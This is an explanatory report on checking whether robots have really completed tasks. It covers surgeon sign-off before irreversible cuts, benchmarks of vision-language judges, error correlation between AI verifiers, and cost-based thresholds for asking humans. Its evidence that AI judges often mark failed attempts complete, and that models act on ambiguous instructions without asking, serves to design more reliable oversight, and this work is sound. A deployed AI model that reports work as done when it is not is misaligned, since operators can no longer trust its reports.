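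Eight successes are also a small sample. The calculation used for pharmacy robots gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 31%. A pig's gallbladder on a bench doesn't bleed or move with breathing, so the rate in living patients could be quite different.

### Why the check has to come before the cut

A surgeon can usually add another clip if the first is loose, but can't undo a cut. The worst error is mistaking the main bile duct, which drains the liver, for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. If the robot cuts the main duct, the patient may need major repair surgery. A perfect sponge count at the end wouldn't reveal the injury, and a check that did would come too late to prevent it.

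Watson and Sides point out that people often confuse checks that prevent an error with checks that reveal one. Revealing an error helps only if someone can correct it before it does harm. For a gallbladder robot, the useful times to check might be as follows.

| Moment | What the verifier should confirm | What the surgeon can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first clip | The robot has found the right duct and artery | Everything |
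| Before each cut | The clips close properly and the blades are between them | The clips and the position of the blades |
| Just after each cut | There is no bleeding or leaking bile | The leak, but not the cut |
| Before closing the patient | Nothing is left inside | A forgotten sponge, but not the cut |

A surgeon would need to sign off only three times, rather than approve all 17 steps. The first sign-off would confirm the duct and the artery before the first clip, and the other two would come before the duct is cut and before the artery is cut. Just before a cut is also a fairly good time to wait, because an anaesthetised patient can normally stay stable for the minute a surgeon needs, though not indefinitely. After a badly clipped artery is cut, the surgeon may not have that minute.

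A check before the cut conflicts with the advice to separate the two verifiers by time and distance, because the surgeon has to decide during the operation, probably from the same camera image as the robot. If the screen already highlights a structure and labels it as the correct duct, the surgeon's check is primed. The surgeon could instead mark the duct before seeing the robot's answer, and the system could then compare the two. It would be better still if the surgeon used information the robot hasn't used, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts with a contrast dye.

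The approval should also apply only to what the surgeon saw. If the tissue shifts or the robot changes its grip after the surgeon has agreed, the blades may no longer be around the same duct. The robot would then have to stop and request approval again. A valid approval covers only the decision to cut. The arm can still slip during the cut, so the check for bleeding afterwards remains necessary.

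The same reasoning applies to any step that people can't undo. A second verifier should confirm the position of a hole in a pressure vessel before drilling starts. In the drug factory, scanning a sack before the worker tips it into the mixer can keep the wrong powder out of the batch, but even a fully independent reviewer who reads the record that evening can only have the batch thrown away.

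## Vision-language models as judges of robot success

A laboratory that runs thousands of robot trials can't have a person watch every one. Many researchers instead use a vision-language model (VLM) to decide whether the robot succeeded. A VLM is a cheap second verifier, but it can judge only what the camera shows. In a broad test published in 2026, the best VLM was wrong about one time in four.

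### From video to verdict

The model receives the robot's instruction and a recording of the attempt, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. The recording can be a full video, a few frames, or one image from before the attempt and one from after. Some models write out their reasoning first, while others give only a probability of success.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built a judge that works alongside a robot's planner. The planner splits a job into steps, such as picking up a cup and placing it on another. After each step, Guardian compares images from before and after, describes them and gives a verdict. If the verdict is success, the robot goes on. Otherwise, it repeats the step or makes a new plan, with Guardian's explanation as a hint, and it can retry up to three times.

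Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe Google's model for robots as a way to choose between retrying a step and moving to the next stage. At the last step, if nobody else checks the result, moving on means marking the task complete.

A judge's mistakes can make a robot perform worse. Pacaud and colleagues had a real robot arm put food in a box, arrange fruit on plates and stack cups. In half the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the arm was working. The team compared Guardian with the general VLM it is based on, which had no training on robot failures.

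| Judge | Normal runs that succeeded | Disturbed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The general VLM rescued many disturbed runs but made the normal ones worse, presumably because its false alarms made the robot redo steps that had worked. Guardian helped in both conditions. However, these results only measure how many tasks the robot completed, not how many of the remaining failures Guardian accepted as successes.

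### Thirteen judges, fourteen collections

*FailBench* is a broad test built from 2,197 recorded attempts in 14 public collections, 12 of them from real robots and two from simulators. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed. About three quarters of the failures were not staged, which matters because a staged mistake can be easier to spot than a peg that stops just short of its hole. The success and failure labels came from the original collections. The benchmark's makers inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any that had wrong or ambiguous labels.

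The researchers tested 13 judges: six general VLMs, two VLMs trained for robot work, and five models trained to detect robot failures. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, had the highest mean balanced accuracy, at 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, scored 0.75, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69. The weakest judge scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

The means hide large differences between collections, as these five examples show.

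| What the robot did | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Average of all 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with staged mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items from one bin to another | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Fifteen kinds of skill, under remote control | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Assembly on a task board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

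According to *FailBench*, the judges did well when the result depended on which object had moved, but were close to guessing when it depended on physical contact. The paper suggests this is because contact can be hard to see, since only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole table may show whether a peg is fully seated. This explanation is based on reading samples and has not yet been tested by sorting all the failures by type.

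The assembly clips show a person guiding a robot arm through actions such as aligning, twisting and pushing parts on a standard board. No judge scored above 0.60 on these clips in the main test. In later runs, Gemma reached 0.61 with the same images and 0.65 when software blacked out everything outside the decisive region. With only 124 clips, differences of a few points may be chance. Even at 0.65, a judge would be a poor basis for marking an important task complete. Checking whether a gas valve is a quarter turn loose is much more like judging these clips than like checking whether an apple is in a bowl.

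The benchmark also has no humanoids, mobile robots or multi-fingered hands. All its arms have two-fingered grippers and work at a tabletop, and only 98 attempts involve two arms. The judges received only images and the instruction, although four of the collections also recorded force or sound. A judge that used those signals might do much better on assembly, but nobody has tested this on the benchmark.

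### Why the developers' own scores are higher

The five specialised judges did worse than one might expect from their developers' results. Each also scored slightly or clearly below the general model its developers built it from when both received the same prompts and images.

On four test sets, Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. It detected 96% of the failures where nothing had changed, but only 61% of those where the robot had handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state. Many failures in this second group are easy to mistake for success, because the robot has clearly done something and the scene looks nearly right.

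Guardian's mean score on *FailBench* was 0.63. It scored 0.74 and 0.85 on the two collections that came from its developers, about as well as they had reported. Without those two, its mean was 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the general model it was built on. Guardian was trained partly on altered recordings of successful attempts, including some in which the first image replaced the last to make it look as if nothing had happened. It may have learned to recognise such alterations better than ordinary failures.

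Published scores are also high because they use plain accuracy, which can be high on an unbalanced test set even when the judge rarely recognizes a success. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a set with 960 failures and 244 successes. A judge that called every attempt a failure would get 79.7% on that set. On 60 attempts from the same source, half of them successful, RoboFAC-7B called 58 failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

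In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, such as a robot lifting the red block when the text said blue. They reported accuracy of 90% in simulation and, after a little extra training, 74% with real robots. They also found that the judge could recognise faulty grasps and rotations in a different simulator. However, the version in *FailBench*, which had been trained on simulated tasks, scored 0.50.

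A plant therefore has to test the judge on its own robot, cameras and tasks rather than rely on a developer's score, or even on the average from a broad benchmark. The test needs to include enough real failures to show how many the judge accepts as successes.

### Which way the judges lean

*FailBench* examined Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning and found that it often identified a reason to doubt success, but the model still answered success. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning considered whether the toy was inside or only at the opening, but did not resolve this. In another case, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers from one camera angle. The model answered success even though two other views showed the grapes still on the table.

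They conclude that the model judges a task successful unless it finds evidence of failure. This interpretation is plausible, but they read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and did not measure how often it holds.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Hard cases probably prompt longer reasoning, so the length itself may not cause errors, but the extra reasoning evidently wasn't enough to get those cases right. One reason may be that when a model starts from a wrong description of the images, reasoning for longer only elaborates on the mistake. When Pacaud and colleagues had a person examine Guardian's reasoning on 300 samples, between 68% and 93% of the errors, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description.

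One collection in the benchmark contains 30 scripted kitchen tasks, all of which failed. Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 of the failures and Gemma caught 22, which suggests that Gemini is more inclined to judge a task successful. The verdicts aren't very stable, though. In a later run with the same images, Gemini caught 17 and Gemma caught 19.

The judges' shared errors allow a rough check of that on the whole benchmark. *FailBench* measures overlap as the number of attempts that two judges both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one of them got wrong. RoboFAC-7B rejects nearly everything, so almost all its errors are good attempts. Its errors overlap with Gemini's by only 0.11 but with Gemma's by 0.28. Gemma must therefore reject many more good attempts than Gemini does. Combining these overlaps with each judge's balanced accuracy over all attempts gives the following estimates, which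 are approximations and do not appear in the benchmark itself:

- Gemini 3 Flash accepts about 36% of failures and rejects about 16% of good results.
- Gemma-4-31B accepts about 14% of failures and rejects about 34% of good results.

So Gemma may well favor success in the unclear cases that people read, but over the whole benchmark it appears to err more often by marking successes as failures. The two models have almost the same average score, yet Gemini would accept more than twice as many false completions. Gemini might suit a warehouse that wants few interruptions, but Gemma would be the better choice for a plant with a dangerous gas line.

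### Showing the judge less

If the decisive detail fills a tiny part of the image, one obvious remedy is to crop out the rest. In a test on the benchmark, a VLM was shown four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. The judge then received the fixed-camera images cropped to that rectangle.

With Gemini in both roles, this corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. Mean balanced accuracy rose by just over two points, to 0.80. It rose by 10.7 points in a simulated collection with a wide view and from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly, but fell by 4.5 points on moving items between bins. Cropping doesn't reliably reduce false completions either. Of the 30 kitchen failures, Gemini caught 17 without cropping and 15 with it, while Gemma's count rose from 19 to 24 with the same rectangles.

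Blacking out everything outside the rectangle helped Gemma almost as much as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image removed most of the gain, so the benefit seems to come from removing distractions. A plant could also install a camera closer to the work, which would add real detail. But the assembly clips already included a view from the robot's wrist, so a closer camera alone may not be enough for tasks like these.

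### Does a second AI judge help?

Two judges that make different mistakes could catch more failures than either does alone. The low overlap of errors in *FailBench* looks promising at first sight, averaging 0.28 across all pairs of judges, where 1 would mean identical errors.

But an overlap of 0.28 is not close to independence. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each get about a quarter of the attempts wrong, and their overlap is 0.27. If x is the share of attempts that both get wrong, then

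x / (0.25 + 0.25 − x) = 0.27

and x is about 0.11. Both judges are therefore wrong on about 11% of attempts. This too is an approximation, because it treats both error rates as exactly 0.25. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and the overlap would be only 0.14.

When Gemini is wrong, Gemma is wrong about 43% of the time instead of 25%. On the scale engineers use for two human checkers, that falls between moderate and high dependence. The shared errors seem more likely to come from recordings that don't show the result clearly, which are hard for every judge to assess, than from the two models having the same maker. Gemini's errors overlap almost as much with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.26).

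On the benchmark, a majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison, at about three times the cost. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote should have scored about 0.82. On assembly, it scored 0.55, lower than Gemini alone. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but all three judges apparently got the same 134 attempts wrong, 6% of the benchmark, and a vote among them can't correct those errors.

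Voting can also take place inside a single model. Grislain and colleagues attached three small classifiers to different layers of their VLM and gave each classifier one vote and the VLM's own answer two. The VLM's answer therefore stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it. The classifiers and the VLM's answer all depend on the same processing of the same image, so voting can do little to correct errors that arise when that processing misses a detail.

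For a high-risk task, a majority vote is the wrong rule because it treats a false completion and a false alarm as equally bad. A plant could close the task only if every judge accepts it. The next table applies this rule to the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, in which 950 tasks succeeded and the robot's self-check left 15 false completions. It uses the estimated error rates for Gemini and Gemma and assumes that their errors are unrelated to those of the self-check. The table gives ranges because the errors the two models share could be mostly accepted failures or mostly rejected successes.

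| Condition for closing | False completions left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini accepts | 5 | 150 |
| Gemma accepts | 2 | 320 |
| Both accept | 1 to 2 | 320 to 410 |

Requiring both Gemma and Gemini to accept a task can never let through more failures than the stricter judge alone. But here, adding Gemini to Gemma prevents at most one more false completion in 1,000 tasks and may cause up to 90 more false alarms. A sensor that measures something else is probably a better use of the money.

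### RoboJev and the newer models

*FailBench* didn't test the strongest models available by the autumn of 2026. Its OpenAI model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and the paper doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Google's robotics models. Its best score of 0.77 therefore doesn't establish the limit of what current models can do.

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested the four newer general models alongside RoboJev, an open judge he had trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. RoboJev takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any others, and gives a probability of success in about a quarter of a second, with computing costs of about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts. Chen used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data, and 459 attempts from laboratories and set-ups absent from that data.

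| Judge | Frames from the main camera | SO-101 arm | Unfamiliar laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev is based on | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% |

The percentages are balanced accuracy. Training raised this score by about seven points on the familiar SO-101 arm but did not raise it in unfamiliar laboratories. RoboJev also ranks attempts less reliably in those laboratories. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, it assigns the successful one the higher probability 89% of the time there, compared with 99% with the SO-101.

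These scores are not directly comparable with those of the older models. On a *FailBench* collection from the same SO-101 source, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78, far below the 0.92 or 0.93 of the newer models. But that collection contains only attempts by the robot controller with the highest success rate, while Chen included seven controllers, and the weaker ones may have failed in more obvious ways. For the unfamiliar laboratories, both tests apparently use the same collection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on a selection of 120 clips from it, while none of the newer models reached 0.80 on Chen's larger set, though they might have done better with more than four frames. The newer models may be much better judges in some settings, but these results don't show that they can judge reliably in unfamiliar ones.

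RoboJev's probabilities are also less reliable in unfamiliar laboratories, where they differed from the actual success rate by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 points with the SO-101. In those laboratories the probabilities were often too low, so a company that called a human whenever the probability fell below a fixed limit would make many more calls than it had planned for.

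Chen warns that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes the detector a safety monitor. He worked alone and had looked at the test sets while developing the model, so the scores may make it look somewhat better than it is. If a company used GPT-6 Astra to check RoboJev's verdicts, the two judges wouldn't be fully independent, because Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled about a fifth of RoboJev's training data and RoboJev may have learned their mistakes.

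### What Google reports

Google has advertised success detection as a central ability of its robot models, but its figures are hard to compare with balanced accuracy. LLM Reference's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview*, an entry in a third-party catalogue, lists 84% for that model's success detection with several cameras. Without separate rates for successes and failures, readers can't tell much about how often the model would mark a failed task complete. Graesser and Xu also caution against comparing the single-camera and multi-camera results, because the tests used different examples.

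*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a successor model that judges success from continuous video as well as still images. It is meant to catch spills and slips during a task, and to confirm that a job such as tightening a light bulb is complete before the robot goes on. In one test, the model sorted video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and got 57.4% right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Even a correct answer wouldn't establish whether a task is finished, because the top level includes both a valve that is almost shut and one that is fully shut.

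The model did better at identifying when something happens, such as when a robot should stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for deciding when to look more closely at a result, but stopping a pour one second late may spill the coffee.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the document that sets out the model's intended uses, prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Deciding whether to let gas into a line would clearly fall under that ban.

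Reading instruments may be a more useful ability for high-risk tasks. Graesser and Xu report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 read gauges and similar instruments correctly 86% of the time, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to work out proportions. A pressure gauge makes it visible to a camera whether a line is holding pressure. But even a 7% error rate is too high for a gas line, and a pressure sensor wired to the control system makes reading the gauge unnecessary.

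### What a camera can close and what it can't

A camera-based judge can reasonably mark a task complete if the result is plainly visible, the judge has done well on that task with that robot, and a false completion would be only a nuisance. Good candidates include sorting parcels into bins and putting fruit in a bowl, where an undetected failure might leave an apple on the table.

A high-risk task isn't suitable for a vision-language judge just because the result is visible. Even RoboJev's 95.2% on a familiar arm means its two error rates average nearly 5%. If people will walk under a stack of heavy boxes, the plant needs either to show in its own tests that the judge accepts failures at a much lower rate, or to close the aisle. If the result depends on how tightly two parts fit, the first choice should be a sensor that measures the fit.

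| Task | What decides success | What should close it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an apple in a bowl | Where the apple is | A camera judge |
| Hanging a car door | Visible gaps and alignment | A camera judge tested at that station |
| Pressing a canister into a tight tray | Whether it is fully seated | A force or position sensor |
| Shutting a gas valve | Whether the line holds pressure | A pressure test |
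| Choosing the duct to cut | Which structure it is | A surgeon, before the cut |

A camera judge can still be useful for the last three tasks if it can reject a result but not accept one. If it detects the canister lying on the floor, the task stays open, whatever the force sensor indicates. If it detects nothing wrong, the task stays open until the sensor or the surgeon has confirmed the result. The judge's bias towards reporting success then can't cause a false completion by itself, and its mistakes only cause delays. The plant has to make sure that nobody skips the sensor check because the judge found no problem.

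A person reviewing the same recording may not judge it any better. Chen had someone label 200 videos published by robot enthusiasts, and in 65 of them the person couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev's verdicts matched the person's labels on 93.3% of the other 135, but no judge can determine a result that the video doesn't show. If an uncertain AI judge forwards such a clip to an operator in a control room, the operator can only guess too without another camera angle, a sensor reading or an in-person check.

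## When a robot should ask a human: costs, accuracy and thresholds

Escalation means handing a case to a human because it meets a set condition, such as low measured accuracy or high possible harm. The escalation threshold is the value at which the robot must stop deciding alone. A badly set threshold makes the robot either act on poor guesses or ask its operator too many questions. A plant can calculate a sensible threshold from costs and error rates, but the calculation also shows that a human answer is sometimes not good enough.

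### What the robot's own sensors can settle

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied a robot arm that has failed at a task and has to choose a repair. It can act on its own diagnosis, consult another of its sensors, or ask a person. They used a simulator so they would know the true cause of every failure. In each trial they introduced one fault, and they kept the trial if the arm failed.

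In grasp failures, the object slips out of the gripper because the grip is weak or the object is heavy or slippery. In detection failures, the robot can't find the object because it is hidden or missing, the light is dim, or the instruction uses a name the robot doesn't know. In placement failures, the container is closed, full or out of reach. Pathak and Krishna trained small classifiers to identify the cause from one sensor's data at a time.

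| Failure | Always naming the commonest cause | Accuracy from images | Accuracy from force data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.35 | 0.55 at best | 0.99 |
| Detection | 0.32 | 0.91 | Not reported |
| Placement | 0.40 | 0.998, but 0.605 from new camera angles | Not reported |

Force data from wrist and gripper sensors identified almost every grasp failure, while even the best image classifier was wrong nearly half the time. Part of this gap comes from the simulator, which doesn't render grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. Still, the result fits *FailBench*, where camera-based judges did little better than guessing when success depended on contact.

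The placement result arose because one of the faults moved the container, so the classifier had learned where the container stood in the picture. A plant that tests a camera check from a single angle could miss the same problem until somebody bumps the camera.

### Models that follow the layout of the question

Pathak and Krishna then showed the failures to six fairly small open VLMs (7 to 16 billion parameters). Each model received eight images and a list of causes, plus the answer "cannot be determined".

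Three models answered "cannot be determined" for almost everything, while the other three almost always named a cause. Much of the first group's apparent caution came from the order of the answer list. When Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from last place to first, Qwen2.5-VL largely stopped choosing it for grasp failures and picked whichever option was second in 33 of 35 cases. They tested three models on two kinds of failure, and this answer largely disappeared in three of the six combinations. Two models from Nvidia's Cosmos family kept choosing it for grasp failures regardless of the order.

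The models also could not reliably diagnose failures when they had no option to refuse. They diagnosed between 31% and 34% of grasp failures correctly, while always naming the most common cause would have scored 40%. On detection failures, two models did somewhat better than this strategy, but none came close to the 0.91 that a small classifier had reached.

The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether their answers were right. Qwen gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. With force data, Pixtral, one of the six models, internally assigned a higher probability to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But a plant would have to test a model to learn whether this probability is informative, since it was useless in other models.

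Pathak and Krishna didn't test larger models, which may do better. However, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in larger commercial models that plan robot actions. The study used 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, each paired with a real image. Some mention an object that isn't there. Others are impossible or ambiguous, such as a request for "the wooden block" when several are on the table. The correct response is to decline or ask for clarification.

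Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most often, for 39.0% of the instructions, while Google's robot model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, declined 16.5%. On average, the six models declined 41.3% of requests for missing objects but only 2.6% of ambiguous requests. GPT-5.4's most common error was to pick one of the plausible objects without asking, and it declined less often when set to reason for longer.

A second check can miss the error when a robot acts on the wrong object. Suppose a plant has two similar drain valves and an operator tells the robot to "shut the drain valve". If the robot properly shuts the wrong one, a pressure test on that valve would pass while the valve the operator meant is still open. The verifier therefore has to confirm that it is testing the intended valve and that the valve is tight.

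When Yeke and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the models explicitly that they could decline, and included examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's score rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. But the main results include only instructions that the robot should decline, so a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. Those results don't show how many sensible requests the robot would also turn down with the new prompt.

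How often a model asks for help depends heavily on how its prompt is written, so for a dangerous task, engineers should set the threshold for asking outside the model.

### Calculating the threshold

Pathak and Krishna calculate the threshold from the robot's measured accuracy and the cost of each choice. They count costs in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 11, because undoing it and starting again adds 10. Asking a human costs 3 because it interrupts them.

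They assume that the human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the chance that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected cost when p, the probability that the robot is right, is 5/8.5, or about 0.588. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

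The threshold for asking falls as the cost of a question rises, from 0.82 at a cost of 1 to 0.24 at a cost of 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask. None of the six models followed this pattern. Qwen asked every time at every cost, while Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the cost was low.

When models did ask, the answers helped greatly. Pathak and Krishna report this result for four models, which chose the right repair 70% to 81% of the time after asking. The human was 80% reliable, which is close to the models' accuracy, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the human.

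Consulting a sensor is sometimes better than asking a human. Pathak and Krishna set the cost of a sensor check at 0.5 and give the model the force data as ten lines of text. Qwen's accuracy on grasp failures rises from 0.31 to 0.51 when it gets this text along with the images, which puts the expected cost of consulting the sensor at about 6.4. The expected cost of asking a human is about 5.5 if a question costs 3, and 8.5 if it costs 6, so Qwen should ask in the first case and use the sensor in the second.

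The small classifier that reads force data with an accuracy of 0.986 would do much better than both. At the same cost of 0.5, its total expected cost is about 1.6. With Qwen, the expected cost of asking the human would be about 2.5 even if the question itself added nothing. For these grasp failures, the best choice is a simple program that reads the right sensor, though it has been tested on only three simulated causes of failure.

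The threshold works only if someone has measured p. Pathak and Krishna suggest staging failures of each type before the robot goes into service, and measuring again whenever the model, the surroundings or the costs change. They used 25 staged failures per type. If a robot diagnoses 8 of 25 correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 17% and 52%. That range is entirely below the threshold of 58.8%, so 25 trials are enough to decide that the robot should ask. A robot that scored 60% would need far more trials because its score is so close to the threshold.

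### Why higher stakes don't keep raising the threshold

A wrong repair can cost much more than ten retries. If W is the extra cost of a wrong repair and everything else stays the same, the formula becomes:

threshold = (0.80 − 3/W) / 0.85

The table also shows what asking would cost a robot whose own diagnosis is right 60% of the time.

| Extra cost of a wrong repair (W) | Ask if accuracy is below | Expected cost of asking |
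|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.588 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.906 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.938 | 114 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.941 | 110,004 |

The threshold never passes 0.80/0.85, or 0.941, however large W becomes, because the human is sometimes wrong too. Of every 85 definite answers, 80 are right and 5 are wrong, so a definite answer is right 94.1% of the time. A robot more accurate than that would do worse by following the human. Higher stakes make both the human's and the robot's errors more serious, but they don't make the human more reliable. Unhelpful answers don't affect the limit, because the robot then does what it would have done anyway.

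If a robot is right 96% of the time and W is 1,000, the expected cost is 41 for acting and 60 for asking. Acting is therefore the correct choice under the formula, but a 4% chance of disaster may still be unacceptable.

The calculation leaves out the option of keeping the task open. If leaving the line empty until a technician arrives with a pressure gauge has a cost of 20, waiting has a lower cost than either acting or asking. This option requires a safe waiting state.

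Another remedy is to improve the check by letting the human say "I can't tell", since wrong answers cause the harm. The human now names a wrong cause in five cases out of 100. Saying "I can't tell" in four of those five would raise the limit from 0.941 to 80/81, or 0.988. An operator can't give that answer on a screen that offers only "yes" and "no".

### How good is a human answer?

The 80% in the formula is an assumption, and a script gave the answers. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how well real people act on a robot's request for help. In an online game, participants had to steer a robot, connect two of its parts, fetch an object, or find the robot and repair it. Some received requests with useful information, such as the names of the parts, and others received the same kinds of request without it. The informed helpers succeeded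 in 76.2% of trials and the uninformed ones in 47.9%.

Requests written by language models led to success rates of 73.9% and 57.5%. This looks like an improvement for uninformed helpers, but Ekpo and colleagues collected the two sets of results separately, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

Carrying out a request differs from diagnosing a failure, so these figures are only a rough substitute for the assumed 80%. Counting every failed trial as a wrong answer lowers the threshold from 0.588 to 0.46 for informed helpers and 0.18 for uninformed ones. This method is probably too pessimistic, because a helper who gives up does less harm than one who connects the wrong part. But the results still suggest that a robot gains little by asking a bystander who lacks the necessary information.

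The robot must also understand the human's answer. In Pathak and Krishna's main tests, the scripted human used much the same words as the list of causes. When they replaced those answers with indirect remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54, and Cosmos3-Nano's fell from 0.77 to 0.48. The other two models' accuracy fell only slightly, to 0.68 and 0.69. Letting the human answer with a fixed set of buttons may therefore be safer than free conversation.

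### When to check before closing a task

The robot in these experiments has already failed, and it needs a diagnosis. A robot that is about to close a task has no known failure to diagnose, so the plant has to decide whether to check a result that looks fine. The same way of comparing costs gives a simple rule. A check is worthwhile if

P × L × c > k

where P is the chance that the task isn't really done, L is the loss from a false completion, c is the share of such errors the check catches, and k is the cost of checking.

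Suppose a false completion would cost 10,000, each check costs 5 and the check catches 70% of false completions. The check is worthwhile if P, the probability of a false completion, is above 5/7,000, or about 0.07%. A plant would need about 4,200 tasks in a row without a false completion to show with 95% confidence that P is below this threshold, and it has good reason to check every task until then.

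The rule makes several assumptions:

- P is the chance of failure among tasks the robot reports as done. A robot that fails often but nearly always notices may have a low P.
- The plant has measured c on failures that got past the robot's own check, so c already reflects any errors the two checks share.
- The cost k includes false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of good results and each false alarm costs 20, k rises from 5 to about 7 and the threshold from 0.07% to 0.1%.
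- Somebody can still fix the problem when the check finds it, and the robot can wait safely in the meantime.
- The plant can put a number on the loss. This is contentious when the loss is a life, and a plant may prefer a fixed rule for such tasks.

As L grows, the chance of failure that justifies a check falls towards zero, whereas the threshold for asking has a limit that higher stakes can't move. This is because the check can only keep a task open. If it is wrong, it either causes a false alarm or lets through a failure that would have gone through anyway. In the repair problem, the human's answer replaces the robot's diagnosis, so a wrong answer can turn a good decision into a bad one. This happened in Austin, Texas, when a remote helper gave a driverless car a wrong answer about a school bus.

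One check may be worth its cost but still not be enough. If P is 1% in the same example, the expected loss is 100 without a check and 30 with one. If each further check makes errors unrelated to those of the others, a second would save another 21 and a third about 6, so both would be worth their cost of 5. A fourth would save only about 2, which is less than it costs. But if the loss includes someone's death, the remaining risk may still be too high, and the plant should look for a more reliable check or change the work.

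### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

All of these thresholds use an average accuracy for a type of task. Ideally, a robot would ask only about the cases it is likely to get wrong, but that requires a confidence score that reflects how likely it is to be wrong in each case. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can make even a poor score useful by comparing it with scores from past cases where the right answer is known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, influenced much of the later work.

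Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option.

The developers first collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. They give each example an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. If they want the robot to be right 85% of the time, they sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st as the limit. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1 in a new situation. If only one option remains, it goes ahead. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.25, both remain and the robot asks a human.

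The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Including the new one, there are 401 scores, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341, and that the correct option is therefore in the set, is 341/401, or 85%. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter limit, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.) The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, but a worse model leaves more options in the set and has to ask more often. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases to plan as well as Google's PaLM 2, which had help in 67%.

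KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the human answers correctly and the robot can carry out the plan. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of trials, just above the 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. So while KnowNo can help a robot choose a plan, the robot still needs a separate check to confirm that it completed the task.

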